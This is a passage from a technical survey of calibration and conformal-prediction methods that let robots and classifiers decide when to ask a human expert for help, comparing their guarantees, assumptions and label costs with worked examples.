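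When the robot doesn't ask, it draws a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × the candidate's estimated total). The learning rate η determines how quickly the robot favours the better candidates. For 1,000 steps and six candidates, the recommended value is about 0.013. If all 100 expected labels show an error of 12 mm, the robot practically stops using 0 and 10 mm, but it picks 20 mm on only 36% of steps and still picks 50 mm on 16%. The interval's width also jumps from step to step, which would make it a poor trigger for requests for help.

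### What the guarantee requires

For M candidates, the expected regret is at most

ln(M)/η + εT + ηT/ε.

The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which candidate is best. The second is the reward lost on requests, and the third comes from the noise in the weighted estimates. With ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3)√ln M, the bound on regret becomes (2√ln M + 1)T^(2/3), so

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√ln M + 1)/T^(1/3).

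The table shows the result for six candidates and β = 0.9.

| Steps | Share of steps with a request | Expected requests | Guaranteed expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 464 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 2,154 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 86% |

A user can raise β to offset the shortfall. Setting it to 0.937 guarantees 90% coverage over a million steps, but over 1,000 steps no value of β guarantees more than 63%. These guarantees are for coverage averaged over the random draws. In a single run of a million steps, coverage is at least 78% with 95% probability. The corresponding bound for 1,000 steps is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

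Intermittent quantile tracking can also work when the robot either asks the expert or acts alone at each step. When it asks, it can still use its current threshold to calculate whether its interval would have contained the expert's action. With p = 0.1, γ = 1 mm and B = 50 mm, the expected miss rate over 1,000 steps is within 6 percentage points of the target. Because the requests are random, the same bound holds on average over the draws for the steps the robot handles alone.

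The method of Skalse and colleagues has a different advantage, low regret, meaning that its total reward comes close to that of the best fixed candidate even though label requests become rarer as the run gets longer. Alternating between very wide and empty intervals would give the right coverage but a low reward.

However, the interval with the highest reward need not have coverage of exactly β. Suppose a 20 mm interval contains the label on 92% of steps. Its average reward is 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.88, less than the 0.90 for the 50 mm interval, which contains every label. The method therefore tends towards the 50 mm interval, although the 20 mm one meets the 90% target. Skalse and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where either the narrowest or the widest candidate was best for many values of β.

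They also propose an adaptive version that corrects β as it goes. It restarts at intervals of doubling length and uses the requests to estimate the coverage so far. If the target is 80% and coverage in the first half was 90%, it sets β to 0.7 for the second half.

The proofs assume that the sequence of observations and labels doesn't depend on the method's choices. This assumption suits a monitor reading a queue of prompts better than a robot, whose next camera image may depend on whether the person took over. The one-step argument for intermittent quantile tracking allows for this dependence.

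### The worst-case cost of a label budget

Asking more often at difficult moments doesn't help in the worst case. If the request probability p_t varies, the last two terms of the regret bound become the expected sum of p_t and η times the expected sum of 1/p_t. For a fixed expected number of requests, the second sum is smallest when p_t is constant. With an expected 100 requests over 1,000 steps, that sum is 10,000 if p_t is always 0.1, but almost 28,000 if p_t is 0.18 on half of the steps and 0.02 on the other half.

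This argument shows only that a constant rate optimizes one particular bound. Skalse and colleagues also show that, unless β = 1, no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3) in this setting, however it times its requests.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. After n requests, the robot's estimate of each candidate's average reward is off by up to about 1/√n. Choosing the wrong candidate can therefore lose about T/√n in reward over the run, and the requests can add up to n to that loss. The sum n + T/√n is smallest when n is roughly T^(2/3).

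Regret can grow more slowly if the system gets feedback on its own actions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) considers a language model that either answers a question or declines, with the user reporting whether each answer was right. Each report also shows how every other threshold that would have led to an answer would have performed. Regret then grows only as √T. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so, ignoring constants, regret is about ten times larger if the system never learns whether its own actions were right.

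The lower limit applies to regret, not to coverage alone, because a robot could get full coverage without asking for any labels by always using its widest interval. The limit also assumes the worst possible sequence. If a robot's mistakes cluster when it touches the whiteboard, asking for labels more often at those moments can still help.

### Tests on images and prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested their method on shifted inputs by training classifiers on standard sets of photographs or handwritten digits, then running them on corrupted versions or on digits from another source. Coverage always exceeded both the guaranteed level and the classifier's own accuracy. It was often well above β, with larger sets than necessary. The adaptive version came closer to the target, especially on the harder datasets. When corrupted photographs replaced clean ones after 10,000 of 30,000 steps, the method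 recovered quickly.

In a second test, a classifier trained only on ordinary prompts sorted prompts for a language model into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 79% for ordinary prompts and 59% for adversarial ones, which are reworded to get past a safeguard. The method requested about 420 labels on 8,584 ordinary prompts and about 345 on 6,404 adversarial ones.

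On the reworded prompts with β = 0.75, increasing the number of candidate thresholds from 8 to 64 reduced the average set size from 5.75 classes to 2.99. Coverage fell from 77.6% to 72.1%, or to about 76% if requests don't count as misses. The guaranteed coverage with 64 candidates was only 48%. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller sets at the same coverage, but the gap was modest given that the other method received only about one label in twenty.

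On four synthetic sequences, an existing general-purpose algorithm had consistently lower regret than the new method. But it was slower, and how often it requests labels is hard to predict, which is a drawback when a person's time is limited.

### Betting that a threshold is safe

A long-run average allows bad stretches if good ones make up for them. In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) aim for a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the system ever uses has a miss rate of at most α. "Anytime-valid" means the guarantee covers all steps at once, so a user can check the results or stop at any time.

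The method treats each threshold as unsafe until the data provide enough evidence against that. It measures the evidence with an imaginary bet. For each threshold, the system starts with one unit of money and bets that the miss rate is below α. If every label arrives, the money is multiplied at each step by

1 + λ(α − err_t),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the threshold really misses at least a share α of the time, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Once it does reach 1/δ, the system accepts the threshold as safe. It uses the lowest threshold that it has accepted along with all higher ones, and until then it outputs every possible label.

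With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the largest bet allowed, each hit multiplies the money by 1.11, so it reaches 20 after 29 hits in a row and the system accepts the threshold. A single miss at that bet would lose all the money, so in practice the bets have to be smaller and the evidence builds up more slowly.

When the system asks for only some labels, it replaces err_t with (obs_t/p_t) × err_t. An unlabelled step then counts as a hit, and a labelled miss counts 1/p_t times. At p = 0.2, a miss counts five times, so the largest allowed bet is smaller. The system needs 149 steps without a labelled miss, or about 30 labels. In this case, asking less often spreads the labels over more steps without reducing their number.

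Xu and colleagues save labels in two other ways. First, they start with the model's own estimate of how likely a miss is at each step and use labels only to correct the difference between that estimate and the outcome. Poor estimates slow the process but don't invalidate the guarantee.

Second, they derive the request probabilities that make the evidence grow fastest within a budget, using a simplified formula for that growth. If c is the chance of a miss given the current observation, the best request probability is proportional to √(c(1 − c)), provided the estimates of c are correct and no request probability exceeds 1.

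Suppose contact makes up a tenth of the steps and has a 50% chance of a miss, while the approach has a 1% chance. With a budget of one request per five steps, the robot should ask on 72% of contact steps and 14% of approach steps. Missing labels then add about 53% less variance than they would at a constant 20% request rate.

The steps where a label improves calibration can differ from the steps where the robot needs help. When a miss is nearly certain, c(1 − c) is close to zero and a label adds little to what the robot already knows, so under this rule the robot rarely asks. But it needs help most on those steps, so a robot that uses this rule to save labels also needs a separate rule for safety.

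Xu and colleagues compared four policies for requesting labels on simulated data and ImageNet photographs, with a target miss rate of 10%, δ = 0.05 and a budget of 30%. The first policy requested every label, the second requested a random 30%, the third used a pretrained model's estimates to choose, and the fourth used estimates that improved as labels came in. For the same number of labels, both policies based on estimates got closer to the ideal threshold than the other two. Under all four, the system ever used an unsafe threshold in fewer than 5% of runs.

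The ImageNet test compares systems after equal numbers of labels rather than equal numbers of steps. A system with a 30% budget needs about 10,000 photographs to collect the test's 3,000 labels, while one that asks every time needs only 3,000. A robot that asks less often to save a person's time therefore takes longer to reach a useful interval.

The guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than long-run coverage does. All cases must be independent draws from one distribution, which rules out an expert shift. After a shift, old evidence can keep an unsafe threshold in use. For instance, with p = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, one unit of money grows to a million after about 1,400 steps without a labelled miss. If the expert then changes and every step is a miss, the money takes about 17 labelled misses, or 85 steps, to fall below 20. Xu and colleagues leave changing distributions to future work.

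A simpler way to get a guarantee that holds at all times is to add a safety margin to the observed miss rate, using a formula from Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro's *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026). For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the system has to output every label until it has 66 calibration cases. After 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points, so the system picks the lowest threshold with an observed miss rate of at most 6.5%. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n, apart from a very slowly growing factor, and Hultberg and colleagues prove that the guarantee would fail if it shrank at a faster rate. Their method also needs independent draws, and it doesn't choose which labels to request.

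### Spending labels when something seems to have changed

Another approach is to request more labels when there are signs of drift and fewer otherwise. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that monitors a deployed classifier for these signs. It compares recent inputs with earlier ones using the network's internal features, and checks whether the network has become less confident. When labels are available, it also checks whether the network's confidence still matches its accuracy.

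The controller estimates the actual error rate by requesting labels for steps chosen at random from a recent window. It then adds a safety margin to the error rate in this sample. If the total is below a limit, such as 20%, the system keeps running. Otherwise it hands cases over to a person and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. The controller requests more labels when the signs of drift grow or when the margin is too wide to tell whether the error rate is below the limit.

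The bound holds however the data change, because its randomness comes from the choice of steps within the window. It is on the error rate of single predictions, but the same reasoning would apply to how often an interval misses. If labels take 50 steps to arrive, as in the experiments, the window ends 50 steps ago and the bound doesn't cover the steps since.

The margin is also expensive. With n labels at step t, it is

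√[ ln(π²n²/(6δ_t)) / (2n) ], where δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

At δ = 0.05, bringing the bound below 20% requires 180 labels without an error at the first step and 371 at step 1,000. Labels from earlier requests can count again while they remain in the window, but a robot that collects 20 labels in an episode could never pass this test.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on medical images from several hospitals, pictures in different styles, and artificially altered photographs. On the hospital images, the full controller never exceeded the 20% error limit, while a version without the bound exceeded it on seven steps. The full controller took 62 steps to recover after a change, compared with 98 for the version without the bound. These figures are inconsistent, because the paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate is back within the limit, so a recovery time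 of 62 steps should mean at least 62 steps above it. The results on the other datasets have the same problem, so they are weak evidence of how well the controller works.

A switch from straight strokes to zigzags could also fail to trigger the early warning, since it barely changes the images. The controller would therefore have to keep requesting some labels even when nothing seems wrong.

### Comparing the methods

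The table includes intermittent quantile tracking with random requests, because it needs the weakest assumptions.

| Method | Assumption about the data | Guarantee | Labels | On a step with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent quantile tracking | Scores are bounded | Expected miss rate over the run approaches the target | A share p of steps, chosen by the user | The interval counts as a hit or a miss |
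| Asking or acting | The sequence doesn't react to the method | Expected coverage approaches β or more, with low regret | About T^(2/3) in a run of T steps | The system outputs no set, which counts as a miss |
| Betting | Independent draws from one distribution | With probability 1 − δ, every threshold used is safe | A share set by the budget; about 30 at the very least for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 | The system can use its set as usual |
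| Drift controller | Errors are bounded | With probability 1 − δ, the bound on the recent error rate holds at every step | At least 180 in the window for a 20% limit | The labels belong to past steps, so the current one continues |

Of these four methods, only intermittent quantile tracking has run on a robot, in Zhao and colleagues' simulations and whiteboard task. The other three were tested on images, prompts or simulated data. Xu and colleagues mention robots only as a possible use, giving the example of a robot that must predict how others around it will move.

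A robot whose expert may change could keep the weak assumptions of quantile tracking and still ask for labels where they are most useful. The noise that a request adds to the threshold depends on the average of (err_t − α)², so the threshold is steadiest when the probability of a request is proportional to the square root of that average. In the example with a 50% chance of a miss at contact and 1% during the approach, the robot would ask on 69% of contact steps and 15% of approach steps. The variance of the threshold's moves is then about 40% lower than with a constant request probability of 20%, for the same number of requests.

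The guarantee for the expected miss rate still holds if the robot's estimates of those chances are wrong, for example after an expert shift, because it depends only on the request probabilities the robot used. The bound becomes slightly looser because its last term depends on the smallest request probability, which is 15% here instead of 20%. For a run of 1,000 steps, this raises that term from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

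## Calibrating before deployment, and for the whole task

Engineers can also calibrate a robot before deployment. They compute a threshold from practice episodes that people have labeled, then keep it fixed while the robot works. The threshold can't adapt if the expert changes technique, but the guarantee applies from the first deployment episode and can cover a whole task instead of single steps.

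### A planner that asks when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for robots that take written instructions. Its system, KnowNo, uses a language model as the planner. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and the probability it gives to each option's letter serves as its confidence in that option.

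The nonconformity score is one minus the confidence in the correct option. Split conformal prediction turns the scores from labelled scenarios into a threshold q, and the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one. With q = 0.7, for example, an option needs a confidence of at least 30%. If the robot gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%, it asks the person to choose. If it gives them 80% and 10%, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

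Under this rule, the coverage guarantee also applies to the plan, provided the person answers correctly. When the set contains the correct option, either the robot takes it or the person chooses it, so the plan goes wrong only when the set omits that option.

Ren and colleagues labelled 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. With that many scenarios, they could also guard against an unlucky calibration set by aiming slightly above the target coverage. For a target of 85%, calibrating at about 89% keeps the true coverage at 85% or more for 99% of calibration sets.

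### One score for a whole episode

A task with several steps needs a stricter guarantee. If each of ten steps has 90% coverage and the misses are independent, all ten prediction sets contain the correct option in only 35% of episodes. The steps also depend on one another, so they aren't exchangeable.

Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a whole episode as one data point and giving it the score of its worst step. If the model's confidence in the correct option is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 over three steps, the episode's score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A threshold of at least 0.4 includes the correct option at the worst step, and therefore at the other two. Calibrating on these scores limits the share of episodes that contain any miss. The method requires only that whole episodes be exchangeable, which they are if the tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. During deployment,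 the robot compares each step's options with the fixed threshold, so it doesn't need to see later steps.

The calibration episodes follow the correct action at every step. Until its first miss, the deployed robot does too, with or without help, so its situations match the calibration data. After a miss, it may reach situations that the calibration data doesn't contain, but the episode already counts as a failure.

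In one test, a real arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%. The plan was right in 76% of 50 trials, and the arm completed the task in 74%. It asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, it completed 38% of the tasks.

A mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target success rate of 85%. Its plans were right 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. It asked for help in 67% of trials. An uncalibrated rule, which added options until their total confidence reached a set level, produced correct plans just as often but asked for help in 81%.

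When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, a language model that favoured certain answer letters regardless of content, 87% of plans were still right, but the robot had to ask for help 86% of the time.

### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) extend this approach to robots that may be unable to do what the person wants. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, samples ten sequences of movements from the base policy. A world model predicts what the cameras would show after each one. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, then assigns a probability to each distinct outcome and to "none of the above".

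The prediction set determines what the robot does:

- If the set contains a single outcome, the robot carries out the movements that lead to it.
- If the set contains several options, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the person meant, rewrites the instruction and tries again.
- If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and correct its movements.

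Yuan and colleagues want the set to contain every acceptable option, not just one as in KnowNo, so that the robot asks about an ambiguous instruction instead of guessing. The score for an episode is therefore one minus the lowest probability given to any acceptable option at any decision. If an instruction allows two outcomes, their probabilities can't both exceed 50%, so the score is at least 0.5. In the calibration data, most ambiguous instructions scored between 0.5 and 0.7 and most clear ones below 0.5, so the ambiguous ones largely determined the threshold.

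The researchers calibrated on 80 instructions per task, half of them ambiguous, with a target coverage of 85%. They had the model first list what the person might mean and then judge the outcomes under each meaning. With the resulting probabilities, coverage reached the target on all three tasks. Asking the model to reason step by step before giving its probabilities worked less well and often led to questions about nearly every instruction.

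The table shows how often the robot carried out a sequence with the right outcome. In one task, a real arm placed a cup in one of two bins, and in the other, a simulated robot fitted a nut over a peg. Each rate comes from 20 trials. The uncalibrated model always followed its most likely answer. In the last column, the robot had also learned from people's corrections.

| Task and instruction | Base policy | Uncalibrated model | Calibrated, with questions | With questions and corrections |
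|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Cup, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Nut, clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Nut, ambiguous | 25% | 0% | 55% | 65% |

Calibration helped most with ambiguous instructions. The final success rate averaged 85% on the cup task but 67.5% on the nut task. The guarantee covers choosing the right response, which may be to ask for help, and counting justified requests as correct brings the nut task to 82.5%, close to the target. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate. The researchers attribute some of the remaining failures to the world model's difficulty with precise contact.

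People had to steer the robot less than under earlier methods. On the cup task, they intervened on 6% of steps, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under EnsembleDAgger. In simulation, they intervened on 6% of steps, compared with 20% under HG-DAgger and 27% under EnsembleDAgger. Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step of intervention, so the comparison would change if answering took longer. They also recalibrate after the robot learns from corrections, because the old threshold was calibrated for the old policy.

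### Certifying a threshold from complete attempts

A more direct way to limit task failure is to run the whole task many times and count the failures. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this with R2-VLA, a method for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step, R2-VLA also gives the model a few relevant expert demonstrations from memory. A small added network predicts how far the model's proposed action is from the expert's, and the robot asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

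The network's predictions don't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, because the certification uses only the outcomes of complete attempts. The user chooses the highest acceptable failure rate ε, the allowed chance δ of certifying an unsafe threshold, and K candidate thresholds. For each candidate, the robot attempts n tasks, with the expert answering its requests, and fails F times. The test then computes

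p = probability of at most F failures in n attempts, if the true failure rate were ε.

The candidate passes if p ≤ δ/K. If several pass, the robot uses the one that led to the fewest requests.

Suppose the user wants a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. At a true failure rate of 10%, the chance of n attempts without a failure is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. Confirming the rate for a single threshold therefore takes 29 attempts with no failures, or 46 with one.

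Trying 20 thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. If all 20 were unsafe and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Dividing δ by 20 prevents this by limiting each unsafe threshold to a 0.25% chance of passing, which requires 57 attempts without a failure. This only doubles the number of attempts per threshold, but each threshold needs its own attempts because changing the threshold changes when the expert steps in, and so what happens next. The 20 thresholds therefore need 1,140 attempts in total.

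Liu and colleagues tried ten thresholds, with 200 attempts for each. They tested the method on four suites of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The suites vary the objects' positions, the objects themselves, the goals and the length of the task. A separately trained policy served as the expert. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites. "Random requests" means the robot made requests as often as R2-VLA but at random moments.

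| Base model | No help | Random requests | R2-VLA | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 54.9% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 60.3% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement disappeared when the robot made requests equally often but at random moments, which shows that the timing of the requests matters. The ConformalDAgger experiments did not include this comparison.

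The success rate met the target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and suite, but the targets were modest. On the suite of long tasks, π₀-FAST had a target of only 40%. Even with the expert acting on two-thirds of the steps, it succeeded 42.7% of the time, compared with 34.2% without help.

The one shortfall was 78.9% against a target of 80%, which chance could explain. But in all three suites where π₀-FAST had that target, the success rate was lower in evaluation than in calibration. With ten thresholds and 200 attempts, a threshold passes the test only with at most 25 failures, which is a success rate of at least 87.5%. In the evaluation, the rates were between 78.9% and 83.2%. Choosing the threshold with the fewest requests may favour one that passed by luck, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the calibration attempts were also easier than the evaluation ones.

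Fewer attempts make the test harder to pass, so the robot has to ask more often. With π₀-FAST, reducing the attempts per threshold from 400 to 50 raised the share of steps on which the robot asked from 45.9% to 55.1%, while average success stayed at about 72%.

### Keeping the guarantee as corrections accumulate

R2-VLA can add the expert's corrections to the memory of demonstrations. This changes what the robot does even though the model's parameters stay fixed, so the old certificate no longer applies. Liu and colleagues prove that the failure limit can still hold in every round of deployment, with probability at least 1 − δ overall, under these conditions:

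- The memory and threshold stay fixed within a round.
- After each update to the memory, the robot repeats the whole test with new calibration attempts.
- Given everything that happened earlier, these attempts are independent draws from the conditions of the coming round.
- The user fixes the number of rounds in advance, and each round's test uses an equal share of δ.

The guarantee therefore continues only because the robot gets a new certificate each round. For five rounds with 20 thresholds, a failure limit of 10% and 95% confidence overall, each threshold needs 73 attempts without a failure per round, or 7,300 attempts in total, all with an expert on call. This is feasible in a simulator but would take a person working with a real arm a very long time.

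The third condition also rules out an unannounced change during a round. If the expert or the surroundings change after the test, the certificate applies only to the earlier conditions, and a fixed threshold does not adjust to the new ones.

In the experiments, success rates rose and requests were made less often as the memory grew. The success rates met their targets in every round after the first update.

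### Different guarantees for different errors

The table compares these methods with the online updates from earlier sections.

| Method | What it limits | When the limit applies | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent quantile tracking | The share of steps on which the expert's action falls outside the interval | On average over a long run | Bounded scores and known label probabilities above zero; the expert may change |
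| KnowNo and uncertainty-aware policy steering | The share of episodes in which a set leaves out a correct option | From the first episode | Episodes like those in calibration, and correct answers from the person |
| R2-VLA | The share of attempts that fail | From the first attempt, with probability 1 − δ | The same tasks, policy, memory and expert as in calibration |

Calibrating before deployment doesn't by itself produce a guarantee about the task. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses conformal prediction before deployment to bound how far a vision-language-action model's action is from the expert's. The bound holds for a single sampled action under calibration conditions. At each step, the robot samples several actions and executes the one with the smallest predicted distance, but the bound doesn't automatically extend to that action. *SentryVLA* also treats the distance only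 as a proxy for the action's quality.

A task can fail even when the interval contains the expert's action, because the robot executes its own proposed action. If a peg fits its hole with 1 mm to spare and the robot's proposed position is 5 mm off, an interval extending 8 mm to either side of that position contains the expert's, but the peg doesn't go in. Average coverage can also be high even if the interval misses the expert's action at the one step that decides the task, as with contact on the whiteboard.

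Conversely, a task can succeed while the interval misses often. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that opens and closes at random while empty. If the expert does this, even a perfect copy of the expert's policy can't predict the next gripper command, yet the command has no effect on the task. To cover the command, an interval must include both open and closed, so a robot that measures uncertainty by the interval's width may ask for help when either command would work.

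They instead train a predictor on the outcomes of whole episodes. At every step, it estimates the probability that the task will eventually succeed. Training moves each estimate towards the one at the next step, because later estimates are based on more information about the outcome. On unseen simulated tasks, this gave better estimates than training every step directly on the final outcome.

If small differences in action have small effects, staying close to the expert's actions guarantees a success rate close to the expert's. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. The robot's failure rate exceeds the expert's by at most the sum, over the steps it handles alone, of the chance that its action leads to a different state than the expert's would. A 1% chance on each of 100 steps adds up to 100 percentage points, so the bound is informative only when the robot's actions are extremely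 close to the expert's. They may have to be even closer at contact, where a millimetre can decide the outcome.

A guarantee can also limit how often a robot fails to ask for needed help, without limiting how often it asks unnecessarily. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) set conformal thresholds on a robot model's uncertainty so that it would miss at most 20% of the steps where it needed help. On tasks like those used for calibration, the threshold on the entropy of the model's outputs caught 82% of these steps, as intended. But only 32% of the requests it triggered were necessary, and the decision whether to ask was right on just 48% of steps. A small network trained on the pattern of several uncertainty measures within each step caught 78% of the steps where help was needed and was right on 89% of all steps, but it had no guarantee.

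### Combining the two approaches

The simplest way to combine offline and online calibration is to choose a starting threshold from practice episodes and then adjust it online. However, an offline guarantee for a fixed threshold no longer applies once the threshold changes.

One could keep a task guarantee by certifying the adaptive robot as a whole. The binomial test uses only the outcomes of complete attempts, so the interval can change within an attempt. ConformalDAgger already resets its interval for every episode, so if the policy also stays fixed during the test, attempts at independently drawn tasks are independent. One could then use the test to choose how wide the interval may become before the robot asks for help, which the coverage guarantee doesn't determine. With five candidate limits on the width, a maximum failure rate of 10% and 95% confidence, certifying each limit would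 require 44 attempts without a failure, or 220 for all five.

After an expert shift, the interval would still adapt and the robot would ask more often, but the certificate would no longer be valid. An unusual rise in requests could therefore be a signal to test the robot again, as could failures during deployment. For example, if the true failure rate were 10%, eight or more failures in 30 attempts would occur less than 1% of the time.

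Online updates could also work directly on task failures. Let c be the robot's level of caution, where 0 means that it never asks and 1 that it asks at every step. After each episode, the update would be

c_{new} = c + γ(fail − α),

where fail is 1 if the task failed and 0 otherwise, and α is now the target failure rate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, a failure raises c by 0.18 and a success lowers it by 0.02. If the task always succeeds when the expert handles every step, c can never exceed 1.18. Starting from 0.5, the failure rate over 100 episodes is then at most 3.4 percentage points above the target, even if the tasks or the surroundings change.

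This version needs only one label per episode, and people can often tell whether a task succeeded without demonstrating an action. But 100 episodes of 100 steps each take 10,000 steps, and an expert who sometimes fails even in full control would weaken the bound. The person also has to judge success by what they now want. For example, if they now want zigzags on the whiteboard, they have to mark a straight stroke as a failure.
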